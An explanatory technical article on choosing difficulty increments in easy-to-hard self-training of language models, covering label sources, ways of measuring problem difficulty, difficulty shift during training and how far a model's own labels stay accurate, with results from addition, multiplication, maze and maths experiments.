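# Choosing difficulty increments when each supervision round tackles harder problems

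## How training in rounds of rising difficulty works

A language model can learn a task from examples, each a problem paired with a correct answer, or label. Training in rounds of rising difficulty lets developers continue after the good labels run out. They start with easy problems that people have labelled. Then they get labels for somewhat harder problems from another source, train the model on these examples, and repeat with still harder problems. Each cycle is called a supervision round. The increment, or step size, is how much harder one round's problems are than those of the previous round.

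Training starts with easy problems because people label them more accurately than hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Labels for hard problems also cost more. When Hase and colleagues put errors into 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, the easy set became the better training data, even for a test made up of hard questions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note that reliable human answers become increasingly infeasible to obtain once a model reaches expert level in a specialised field.

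Training only on labeled easy problems works surprisingly well. Hase and colleagues found that it usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on labeled hard problems did. But their models had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the figure can fall as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems widens. On college science questions, it dropped from 74% to 57% when the training questions went from eighth-grade to third-grade level. To bridge a wider gap, a model probably needs to practice on the hard problems themselves, which requires a way to label them.

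### History: from ordering examples to labelling them

According to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first formalised easy-to-hard ordering for supervised learning in 2009, under the name curriculum learning. They showed that a curriculum can speed up learning and improve final performance on simple shape-recognition and language tasks. Much of the follow-up work concerned how to score difficulty. *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021) reports that Bengio's group wrote the scores by hand, self-paced learning (2010) used the error of the model being trained, and Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) used the error of a separate pre-trained model.

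The evidence for ordering examples from easy to hard has been mixed. Hacohen and Weinshall found that showing the hardest examples first hurt performance, but *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) lists cases where an automatic search found that hard-to-easy order worked best.

In that older work, the hard examples usually came with labels, so a poor order slowed training or reduced accuracy somewhat. Later methods use the order to produce the labels. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites iterated amplification as a precedent. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed that method in 2018 to build training answers for hard problems from a model's answers to easier subproblems. In 2023, Zhang and Parkes took a model from 6-digit to 24-digit addition by training it on its own solutions to increasingly long sums.

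### One round, step by step

Addition is also the clearest picture of how a round works. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small model from scratch on 2 million correctly labelled sums of numbers with up to 10 digits. Their first round then went like this:

1. **Choose problems.** A script draws 50,000 random pairs of 11-digit numbers. Problems of about equal difficulty form a difficulty level, and here the level is just the number of digits.
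2. **Obtain labels.** The current model answers all 50,000 sums. Each answer becomes a self-generated label (many papers say pseudo-label), whether or not it is right.
3. **Filter.** A model working beyond its training range tends to drop digits, so its wrong answers are often too short. The script throws out any answer more than two characters shorter than the longest one in its batch. It never looks at the true sum.
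4. **Train.** The model takes 3,000 more training steps on a mixture of the original sums and the new ones. The newest data gets about half of the draws.
5. **Raise the difficulty.** The updated model moves on to 12-digit sums.

The procedure depends on the model already getting most of the next round's problems right. For example, a model trained on sums of up to 10 digits must get most 11-digit sums right. This held for about sixty rounds in this experiment, but it doesn't always hold. When Shin and colleagues tried the same one-digit schedule on models trained on three to seven digits, progress stopped at nine digits.

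Researchers use addition because a computer can compute every true sum, so they can measure label accuracy (the share of a round's labels that are correct) while keeping the true sums out of training. Addition also makes the first step easy, since a script can generate as many 11-digit sums as needed. In other subjects, someone has to find the problems and sort them by difficulty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, used a more realistic set of problems, with 2,000 labelled mathematics problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a ten-point competition scale and 18,000 unlabelled ones rated 5.0 to 10.0.

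### Where the labels come from

Labels for the harder problems can come from the model itself, from a weaker model or from an external checker.

The model can label problems in several ways, and the crudest is to use a single answer to each problem. A majority vote samples many answers to the same problem and takes the most frequent one as the label. According to He and colleagues, all such methods assume that agreement between samples correlates with correctness. The votes can also come from separate models. Lee and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and kept a multiplication problem only if at least four gave the same answer. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, while the labels that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time.

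The vote there both picks an answer and decides whether the problem stays in the round. Yu and colleagues divide the second decision into three cases. If all the sampled answers agree, the problem goes into training. If they differ a little, the model reviews its candidates and settles on one. If they differ a lot, the problem waits for a later round, when a better model tries again.

Shin and colleagues use a different method, composition, to get labels from the model. They cut a long sum into short blocks, have the model add each block, and join the results, skipping any sum where a digit would carry from one block into the next. The model then trains on the whole sum.

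A weaker model can also do the labelling, usually as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. In the best-known work of this kind, the "weak-to-strong" experiments of Burns and colleagues (2023), a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Some proposals extend this to a chain in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

An external checker is a program or procedure that determines whether an answer is right without relying on the model. It is useful wherever checking is easier than solving. Finding the shortest path through a maze takes a search, but in the loop-free mazes that Lee and colleagues used, confirming one only requires checking that each move is legal and that the path ends at the goal without visiting any point twice. A checker for programs can run the code. In the training loop of *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does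 Not Compound* (2026), a model writes programs from a few visible input-output examples, and only those that also work on held-out examples go into the next round. The model still writes every training target in such a loop, and the checker only filters them.

### Missing signal and false labels

Suppose a round brings 1,000 new problems and the model gets 10% of them right. With a perfect checker, the model trains on only the 100 correct answers. With unfiltered self-labelling, it trains on all 1,000, including the 900 wrong ones. If the step in difficulty is larger and the model gets only 1% right, the checker leaves 10 training examples, while self-labelling still yields 1,000, of which 990 are wrong.

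If the increase in difficulty is too large, the model gets no training signal when a checker verifies its answers, and it trains on wrong labels when the labels come from the model itself or a weaker one.

Sampling more answers per problem helps when a checker selects the correct ones, but it can make a majority vote less reliable. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, then *m* tries produce at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. At *p* = 10% and 16 tries, the probability is about 81%, so the checker would now find a usable example for about 815 of the 1,000 problems. (This assumes that every problem has the same 10% chance. If the model always solves 100 of them and never solves the rest, more tries gain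 nothing.) With a majority vote, if the right answer turns up 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make the vote more certain to pick the wrong one. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

Shin and colleagues observed both failures. In one experiment, a model trained on chains of one and two string operations had to apply five in a row. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of copying given ones, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each answer with others sampled for the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all score 0. The model never sampled a correct answer, and its accuracy was still 0% after 80 million generated tokens. In the other experiment,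 a model trained on its own unfiltered answers to addition problems, which grew by two digits per round. It had plenty of training data, but after eight rounds it scored 0% on every length beyond the seven digits it had started with.

A round that fails because no answers are accepted is easy to notice. A wrong majority answer can go unnoticed, because training on it makes the model produce that answer more often and the votes look more unanimous than before.

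A strict filter can turn false labels into missing ones. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), a majority answer becomes a positive label only if it clearly dominates the alternatives; otherwise, the model gets no positive label for that problem. A confident wrong majority still gets through. A round can also do harm even when a checker verifies the answers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on grade-school word problems for three rounds, keeping only verified answers. With 2,400 questions per round, its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.7%, but with 600 it fell to 23.5%, so training on too few correct examples can leave a model worse off than no training.

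Partly wrong labels can help reinforcement learning get started even when the model produces no answers that the checker accepts. Shin and colleagues first briefly trained their string model on 512 composed labels, only 77% of which were correct. Reinforcement learning then reached 19.2% accuracy with half the tokens used by the run that had stayed at zero.

### The question of increments

The hardest difficulty level with trusted labels is *d*₀, and the target level is *D*. A schedule lists the levels for R rounds, *d*₀ < *d*₁ < … < *d*_R = *D*, and the number of problems in each round. The increment of round *r* is *d*_r − *d*_(r−1). A budget limits the total spent on generating answers, checking them and training. The goal is to choose the number of rounds and the increments that give the highest success rate at *D*, which is the probability that one sampled answer is correct.

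Suppose the target for the addition model is 70 digits. Adding one digit per round takes 60 rounds. At 50,000 problems and 3,000 training steps per round, that is 3 million problems and 180,000 steps. Adding five digits per round takes 12 rounds, which requires a fifth as many problems and steps, or allows five times as many problems per round for the same total. But the model then has to be right on sums five digits longer than any it has trained on. The slower schedule requires far less extrapolation each round, but errors can enter the training data in 60 rounds instead of 12.

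Another option is to use no schedule. Liu and colleagues compare easy-to-hard rounds with a fixed mixture, in which every round draws on all difficulty levels in constant proportions under the same budget. If a set of increments can't beat the mixture, sorting the problems by difficulty isn't worth the effort.

How much to increase the difficulty each round depends on where the labels come from. If a checker verifies the answers, the planner wants as many useful correct examples as possible for the money, and can accept a low success rate if sampling is cheap. If a model produces the labels, they must be accurate enough that the next round starts from a model at least as reliable as the current one, which usually means a smaller step or a stricter filter.

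Choosing an increment requires a unit for the difference in difficulty between levels. For addition, the number of digits is enough. Liu and colleagues instead use the ratio of success rates on neighbouring levels, so a drop from 60% to 50% counts as a step of 1.2. This ratio also works for problems without a countable measure of difficulty, but measuring success rates requires correct answers or a checker.

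## How the difficulty of a problem is measured

Addition problems can be graded by their number of digits, but few subjects have such a convenient count, so researchers also grade problems by human judgement, by how often models solve them, or by how much a model's answers vary. These measures often rank the same problems differently. Researchers usually compare two measures with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

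### Structural size

Structural size is a count of something in the problem, such as the digits in a sum, the nodes in a maze or the steps on the shortest path through it. Measuring it requires no human graders or test runs. A script that generates problems can usually set their size directly. Lee and colleagues used size for every task they studied.

The amount of arithmetic in a multiplication problem is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. Multiplying two 5-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products, while multiplying a 6-digit number by a 1-digit number takes only six. Yet Lee and colleagues count the 6-by-1 problem as harder, because their model had trained only on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. This order is part of their definition of difficulty, not an experimental result. For a model, difficulty depends a lot on how far a problem lies outside its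 training data.

Adding one digit to each number isn't always a small step. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication worked badly, so Lee and colleagues kept one number at six digits and lengthened the other by one digit per round, from 6-by-1 to 6-by-6.

Problems of equal size can also differ in difficulty. When Lee and colleagues wrote their sums backwards, with the last digit first, the model progressed from 16-digit sums to 100-digit ones without any filtering of its labels. With sums written the normal way, an unfiltered model got worse after a few rounds. Each digit of a backwards answer depends on only two digits and a carry, whereas the first digit of a normal answer can depend on every carry to its right.

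Even the names used in a problem can affect its difficulty. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 block-stacking puzzles, and it produced valid plans for 27. When they replaced the names of the actions and relations with meaningless tokens, the model solved only 16, although the number of blocks and the shortest solution stayed the same. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample is small, but no structural count could have predicted a drop.

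### Human grading

People who know the subject have to assign school grade levels, contest levels and expert ratings. Many public problem sets already include these labels, but labeling new sets is expensive.

A question that is easy for people can be hard for models. One third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, and this one was in the hardest tenth of its set. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest tenth. A schedule based on school grades would have put the third-grade question first, even though it was harder for the models.

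### The current model's success rate

The most direct measure of a problem's difficulty is the current model's success rate, estimated as the share of correct answers in a sample. This requires an answer key or a checker, and many sampled answers, because the estimate is noisy. With *G* answers and a true success rate *p*, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*G*). For a problem the model solves half the time, that is 18 percentage points with 8 answers and 9 points with 32.

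*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) sorts problems into overlapping bands by the number of correct answers out of 8. The easiest band is five to seven correct, the medium band is three to five, and the hardest is one to three. A problem with a true success rate of exactly 50% falls outside the medium band 29% of the time by chance.

Problems that the model almost never solves are harder to measure. If the success rate is 1%, all 8 answers will be wrong 92% of the time, so the problem usually looks impossible. Cai, Fang and colleagues deal with this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) by sampling up to 256 answers and recording when the first correct one appears. They average three such runs per problem and use the result to define five levels. The last column below is a rough conversion, based on a model with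 success rate *p* needing 1/*p* tries on average.

| Level | First correct answer | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1st try | above 50% |
| Medium | 2nd to 8th | 12.5% to 50% |
| Hard | 9th to 32nd | 3% to 12.5% |
| Frontier | 33rd to 256th | 0.4% to 3% |
| Beyond | none in 256 | below 0.4% |

(Other researchers use "frontier" more loosely, for any problem that a model solves sometimes but not reliably.)

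The levels separate very hard problems that a sample of 8 would group together, but measuring them takes a lot of computation and is still imprecise. Three runs can take 768 answers for a single problem, and Cai and colleagues repeat all the measurements at the start of each round. For a problem with a 10% success rate, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 5.5 tries around a mean of 10, so the problem could easily be rated either Medium or Hard.

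### Item response theory

A success rate describes one problem and one model together. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, splits it into the difficulty of the question and the ability of whoever answers. In its basic form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. Its chance is 73% at difficulty 0, 27% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 3. A stronger model with an ability of 2 has a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

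Software estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers, so the method needs an answer key and many test takers. Kordi and colleagues used models as the test takers. They collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that had scored thousands of models on the same benchmarks, and didn't run any models themselves for this step. They had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of six question sets. They fitted the formula to each set separately, then sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups.

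Two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fitting did worse as the groups got harder, so the ranking carries over to other models to some extent. Refitting with a random quarter of the models also gave almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of at least 0.998). But a random quarter has the same mix of models as the whole, so this result shows that there were plenty of models without showing whether a different kind of model would produce the same order.

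Difficulty is hardest to measure for questions that no model gets right, because the data only show that it is beyond every model's ability. Kordi and colleagues also tried a more elaborate formula in which each question has its own ceiling on the chance of success. They went back to the basic formula because the new one placed some of the questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale, since a low ceiling explains the failures just as well as high difficulty does. A question with a wrong answer key will also look very hard, though they found only five of these in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

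This ranking mostly agrees poorly with human ones. Kordi and colleagues found that most of its correlations with school level, expert ratings, question length and similar measures were below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps in the solution had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH figure probably understates the agreement, because the study used only problems from the top human difficulty level, which leaves little variation to detect.

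Human ratings of difficulty agree better with model error rates on samples that span the whole range of difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the error rates of eight models with human-derived difficulty on two sets of contest mathematics and found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54. Contest levels therefore help predict which problems models will miss, but they are too imprecise to show whether one group of problems is slightly harder than another, which a small increment requires.

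Earlier work partly hid the disagreement between human and model measures of difficulty. Easy2Hard-Bench (2024) also applied item response theory to leaderboard results, but according to Kordi and colleagues it searched for the subset of models whose ranking best matched human judgement, so some agreement was built in. Hase and colleagues relied heavily on human measures such as grade level, so some of their "easy" questions may have been hard for models.

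### Measures that need no correct answers

Success rates and item response theory both require correct answers, which aren't available when a model labels its own problems. The alternative is to estimate difficulty from the model's behaviour. The most common measure is the share of sampled answers that agree with the majority. Others include how much rewording the question changes the answers, how long the solution is, and how uncertain the model is about each word it writes.

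Bao and colleagues tested several of these signals on 500 problems from each of their two contest sets. For each model, they compared each signal with the share of the other models that got the problem wrong. They left out the model under study so that its own mistakes wouldn't affect both sides of the comparison.

| Signal from one model | Correlation with other models' error rate (two contest sets) |
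|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.56 and 0.53 |
| Spread of sampled answers (entropy) | 0.51 and 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 and 0.57 |
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.26 and 0.24 |

The first three also worked on problems that the model had answered correctly. For example, Qwen3-8B's correct answer to a problem about complex numbers made the problem look easier than it was. Six of the eight models got the problem wrong, and over seven rewordings Qwen3-8B gave the right answer only twice, the same wrong answer three times and no readable answer twice.

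Asking the model how hard a problem is is less reliable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam on a scale of 1 to 10. They could pick out the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success rates. A rating from a different model can be good enough for a rough schedule. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) reports that a curriculum built on GPT-4o's ratings beat training without one, though measured success rates gave larger gains. A model can also judge which of two problems is harder, and many such judgements can be turned into scores, a method that *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) lists among recent alternatives. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates difficulty without generating answers, using the model's internal activations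 as it reads the question.

Judging difficulty by a model's agreement with itself is circular. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem nine times out of ten, its majority share is 90%, the same as for a problem it gets right nine times out of ten, so both count as easy. Training on the wrong answer increases the agreement further, and a schedule that moves on whenever agreement is high would then raise the difficulty even though the model still gets the problem wrong.

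Bao and colleagues avoid this circularity by checking the signals against other models' results and an answer key. But the models they tested hadn't been training on their own majority answers, so the correlation of 0.5 may not hold after such training. A few problems with trusted answers at each difficulty level would show whether it does, if someone can supply them.

### Difficulty moves as the model learns

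A problem's measured difficulty for a model starts to go out of date as the model trains further. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 grade-school problems through one run of reinforcement learning, sampling 32 answers per problem at each of 14 checkpoints. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. The order of the problems stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, but only 56 of the 270 problems that started in the medium band were in it at the end. Another 104 had moved in from outside, for a final total of 160.

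Some of this movement is noise. Ignoring changes smaller than 12.5 points, Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, getting easier and then harder or the reverse. But 12.5 points is only one standard deviation of the difference between two 32-answer estimates for a problem with a true success rate of 50%. When they ignored changes smaller than 25 points, the figure fell to 5%. The overall rise in success rates is real, but most of the reversals could be chance.

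An old ranking can therefore order problems well enough and still be wrong about which ones are now of medium difficulty. In another run, Li and colleagues fixed the order of all the problems before training. By step 5,500, the expected success rate on the next 500 problems was 40%, but the actual rate was 56%. Training in the fixed order still scored slightly higher on the test set than training with no order, 65.2% against 64.4%.

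When the difficulty of problems changes during training, the straightforward remedy is to measure it again. Cai and colleagues measure every problem before each of their three rounds. *Learning Like Humans* (2025), which calls this change "Difficulty Shift", uses less compute by re-estimating and re-sorting only the next batch.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the new sampling by reusing old answers. It stores each answer with its mark (right or wrong) and the probability the model assigned to it at the time. Later, it computes the answer's probability under the current model and divides that by the old probability to get the answer's weight, which is kept within limits so that no single answer dominates. The problem's new difficulty is the weighted share of wrong answers.

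Suppose the store holds two right answers and two wrong ones, so the problem's difficulty is 50%. After some training, each right answer is three times as probable as before, and each wrong answer is half as probable. The weights are then 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the difficulty falls to 1/7, or about 14%, without the model generating any new answers. For a problem with no stored answers, the method starts from the measured difficulty of similar problems.

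Zhou and colleagues compared several difficulty estimators against fresh samples while they trained a small mathematics model. Two independent sets of fresh samples differed by about 0.17 on average, so no estimator could be expected to get closer than that. The existing methods, including the failure rate from the last time the model saw the problem, were off by more than 0.25, and their errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. The reweighted estimate was about as accurate as fresh sampling. Better estimates made training faster but did little to improve final accuracy, which was 69.8% whether problems were selected by the reweighted estimate or by the model's own, much cruder ratings.

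Reweighting can't show progress on a hard problem if every stored answer to it is wrong, because the weighted share of wrong answers is then 100% whatever the weights are. Someone has to sample new answers to find out whether the model has become able to solve the problem.

Human difficulty labels don't change as a model improves. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict difficulty from a model's internal activations. As a small mathematics model improved through reinforcement learning, the probes became better at predicting human labels and worse at predicting difficulty derived from language models' performance. Lugoloobi and Russell see this as a reason to prefer human labels. The result shows that human labels describe something stable, but because they are fixed, they can't be used to tell what the model has just learned.

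### Whether the order is the same for every model

A fixed list of difficulty levels assumes that problems have the same order of difficulty for every model. The basic item response formula makes the same assumption, because it uses the same difficulty values for every model.

The assumption holds only roughly. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and ranked the same problems by each group's error rate. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 on one contest set and 0.52 on the other. Four models can produce only five different error rates, so many problems tie, which probably lowers both correlations. For a set of word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs of models, with closer agreement within the Qwen family than between families.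 In *RELIC* (2025), where models decide whether a string fits a given grammar, most models had trouble with the same items. The exceptions were two small GPT-4.1 models, whose bias towards answering yes makes some items look easy for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, use the assumption to filter problems. They rank a series of models from weakest to strongest and keep only the problems that every model below some point fails and every model from that point on solves. This removes problems that a weak model solved by luck or by a shortcut.

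One study sorted chess puzzles by the level at which a model with adjustable playing strength switched from failing to solving them. Among the puzzles with a clean switch, the average human rating rose from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest. Without this filter, the average for all the puzzles each level solved stayed between 1352 and 1360. Some problems therefore do have a shared order of difficulty, but a planner needs a series of models and an answer key to find them.

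### From a measure to a step size

With structural size, the increment is the difference in size, so going from 10 digits to 11 is an increment of one. This number alone doesn't measure how much harder the new problems are, as the jump from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 showed.

Human grades and model ratings can also be subtracted, but nobody knows whether the step from third to fourth grade equals the step from seventh to eighth. The size of a step also depends on the scale. When *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* switched from success rates on a scale of 0 to 100 to ratings from 1 to 5, it had to change its step setting to 2.5. When difficulty is measured with a series of models, as in *Level Up*, one step is the set of problems that the next stronger model can solve and the current one can't.

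A majority share has no fixed conversion to accuracy, so someone first has to check how often a 70% majority is right on problems with known answers at that level.

There are two ways to calculate the step in difficulty between neighbouring levels from their success rates. Liu and colleagues use the ratio of the two rates. The other measure is the gap on the ability scale of item response theory. For a single model, this gap is the difference in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between the two levels, where *p* is the success rate. If a model solves 80% of problems at the current level, the formula predicts 60% after a step of one unit and 35% after a step of two.

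The two conversions can disagree sharply, as three steps with the same ratio show:

| Success rate before and after | Ratio | Gap on the ability scale | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% → 82.5% | 1.2 | 3.04 | 1% → 17.5% |
| 60% → 50% | 1.2 | 0.41 | 40% → 50% |
| 6% → 5% | 1.2 | 0.19 | 94% → 95% |

With a checker, the ratio is the more useful number. A model needs 1/*p* tries on average to produce a correct answer, so a ratio of 1.2 always means 20% more sampling for each usable example. When the model's own answers become the labels, the ratio greatly understates the danger in the first row, where the share of false labels rises from 1% to 17.5%. The ability gap reflects that increase.

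Neither number is defined when the measured success rate is zero. The planner then has to either sample more answers, as Cai and colleagues do, or estimate the difficulty using stronger models that sometimes solve the problem.

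## How far ahead a model's own labels stay accurate

A model's safe range is how far beyond its training data, in difficulty levels, its labels stay accurate enough to train on. Training can continue if the next round's problems fall within this range, but if they go too far past it, the model trains on its own errors and gets worse.

Suppose a model has trained on levels up to *L*, and *a*(*k*) is the accuracy of its labels at level *L* + *k* after any filtering. For a minimum accuracy τ, the safe range is the largest *K* for which *a*(1), …, *a*(*K*) are all at least τ.

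The minimum label accuracy depends on how accurate the next round's labels are after the model trains on the current ones. Suppose 97% of a model's 17-digit labels are correct, but after training on them it gets only 95% of 18-digit sums right. The next round then starts with worse labels than this one did, so 97% was too low. The name "safe range" comes from Lee and colleagues, who mostly used a minimum of 99%. In one test, they trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, written with the last digit first. When a model got less than 98% of 11-digit sums right, training it on more of its own 11-digit answers made it worse. Above 98%, training on more of them had no clear effect. The ten models differed only in their random seeds and training samples, so models trained on the same task can have different safe ranges.

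A model's own labels stay accurate over a much narrower range of difficulty than the range over which it generalises from correct labels. Hase and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B ten worked examples and tested it on college science questions. Its accuracy was between 52.8% and 55.3% whether the examples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college, so third-grade examples helped almost as much as college ones. But if the model had labelled those college questions for another round of training, about 45% of the labels would have been wrong.

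Most problems at the frontier, where a model succeeds only sometimes, lie beyond the safe range. At a 50% success rate, half of the model's unfiltered labels are wrong.

### Schedules that add one level at a time

Lee and colleagues tested small steps on several tasks, using 14-million-parameter models they trained from scratch. Most schedules added 50,000 self-labelled problems per round.

| Task | Levels with correct labels | Increase per round | Filter | Result |
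|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition (last digit first) | 1 to 16 digits | 1 digit | none | near-perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 characters | 1 character | none | perfect past 120 characters after about 100 rounds |
| Ordinary addition | 1 to 10 digits | 1 digit | answer length | over 98% up to 70 digits after 60 rounds |
| Multiplication | up to 5-by-5 digits | 1 digit on one number | answer length and vote | near-perfect up to 9-by-9 at round 31 |
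| Mazes with longer paths | 1 to 9 moves | 1 move | vote | paths of up to 30 moves |
| Mazes with more nodes | 10 to 30 nodes | 3 nodes | vote | labels stayed over 99.7% correct |

Labelling every length of reverse addition from 17 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds and 4.2 million self-labelled sums, about twice the number of correct sums the model started with.

The jump from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication was too large for the model, which writes out one intermediate step for each digit of the second number. A 6-by-6 problem has both longer numbers in each step and more steps than any problem in the training data, while 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems are each new in only one of these ways. Starting from those and adding one digit per round, the model reaches 6-by-6 in six rounds. Going on to 7-by-7, 8-by-8, 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 takes another seven, eight, nine and ten rounds, for a total of 40,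 or 41 with the initial training on correct labels.

One more level was usually safe in these schedules, at least with a filter, but they don't show how many more would have been safe.

### The safe range can grow

After each round, Lee and colleagues counted how many extra lengths each model could solve with over 99% accuracy. For copying and reverse addition, this count grew roughly linearly from round to round, so a fixed step of one digit used a shrinking share of the safe range.

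If the range grows with the length already learned, and each round uses all of it, the trained length grows exponentially. Suppose the safe range is always a fifth of the trained length, rounded down. A model trained on 20 digits could go to 24, then 28, 33, 39 and so on, passing 100 in the tenth round. Reaching 100 by adding one digit at a time would take 80 rounds.

In each round, Lee and colleagues' faster schedule draws self-labelled problems evenly from every difficulty level on which the current model scores over 99%. The other settings stay the same, so fewer rounds also mean fewer training steps. The schedule sped up training on copying and reverse addition, and in multiplication the model reached perfect 10-by-10 results in 19 rounds instead of 41.

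But Lee and colleagues used test-set accuracy to choose the levels in the faster schedule. They had the true answers at every length, which a developer relying on self-generated labels usually wouldn't. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that practical use would need another way to estimate the range. The 19 rounds are therefore closer to a best case, since the researchers never had to guess how far the schedule could go.

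Lee and colleagues also ran reverse addition on two open models, Llama-1B and Llama-3B, which were pretrained on large amounts of general text. The 3B model extrapolated further than the 1B model, and with the faster schedule both progressed more quickly than the 14-million-parameter model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the Llama models were also at least 70 times larger and kept their original way of encoding word positions, which the small model lacked.

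### Some tasks allow the length to double

How far a model can extrapolate depends partly on the structure of the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model applies a chain of instructions to a starting value and writes down each intermediate value.

In one version, the instructions are rotations of six values, so for any two values, exactly one instruction turns the first into the second. A model trained on chains of 5 instructions was nearly perfect on chains of up to 160, so it needed no further rounds.

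In the other version, each instruction shuffles five values. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 send a given value to any particular position. The model can therefore use the wrong instruction during training and still get the right answer, so it learns to find the right instruction less precisely. Longer chains contain more wrong instructions that it could use by mistake, and its accuracy drops much sooner than in the rotation version.

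For the shuffling task, Huang and colleagues proved that a model trained on its own answers at one length can solve chains twice as long, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the target length. In their experiment, the model started with correct answers at length 5 and labelled its own problems at lengths 10, 20 and 40. After three rounds, it was nearly perfect up to length 160. Adding one instruction at a time would have taken 35 rounds to reach length 40.

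The proof covers a one-layer model on this particular task, and its self-generated labels are correct at every stage. Doubling doesn't always work. Shin and colleagues had a model find routes through grids of connected rooms, where the first step, from one room to two, was already a doubling. Training on the model's direct answers under that schedule gave little or no improvement.

### The labelling method matters too

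A model can often label harder problems than it can answer directly if it works through them in steps. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, based their addition experiment on this difference. After training on sums of up to 6 digits, their larger model was poor at answering 7-digit sums directly, but it could almost perfectly carry out a single reasoning step, which adds the last digits and leaves a sum one digit shorter.

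Each round used the stepwise method to make labels for the direct one:

1. The model shortens a new sum by one digit, then directly guesses the rest of the answer.
2. It repeats this until it has shortened the sum five times and made five guesses at the full answer. The most common guess becomes the label.
3. It does the same with the two numbers swapped. If the two labels differ, the script discards the problem.
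4. The model trains to give the accepted answers directly, along with new examples of single reasoning steps.

The difficulty rose by one digit once the model passed a test on the lengths it had already trained on. On 128 held-out problems of each type, it had to get at least 75% of direct answers right at the current length and 100% of the reasoning steps right. Zhang and Parkes required lower accuracy on direct answers because the voting and swapping could tolerate more errors in them.

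The larger model, with 582 million parameters, went from 6 digits to 29. (Lee and colleagues give the result as 6 to 24 digits, but 24 was where the smaller model stopped, after starting from 8.) Both runs ended when the model failed to learn the next length. Zhang and Parkes then tested direct answers on 100 sums at each length:

| Digits beyond the last length with at least 98% accuracy | 582M model (29 digits) | 300M model (24 digits) |
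|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 91% |
| 2 | 79% | 33% |
| 3 | 52% | 0% |
| 4 | 26% | 0% |
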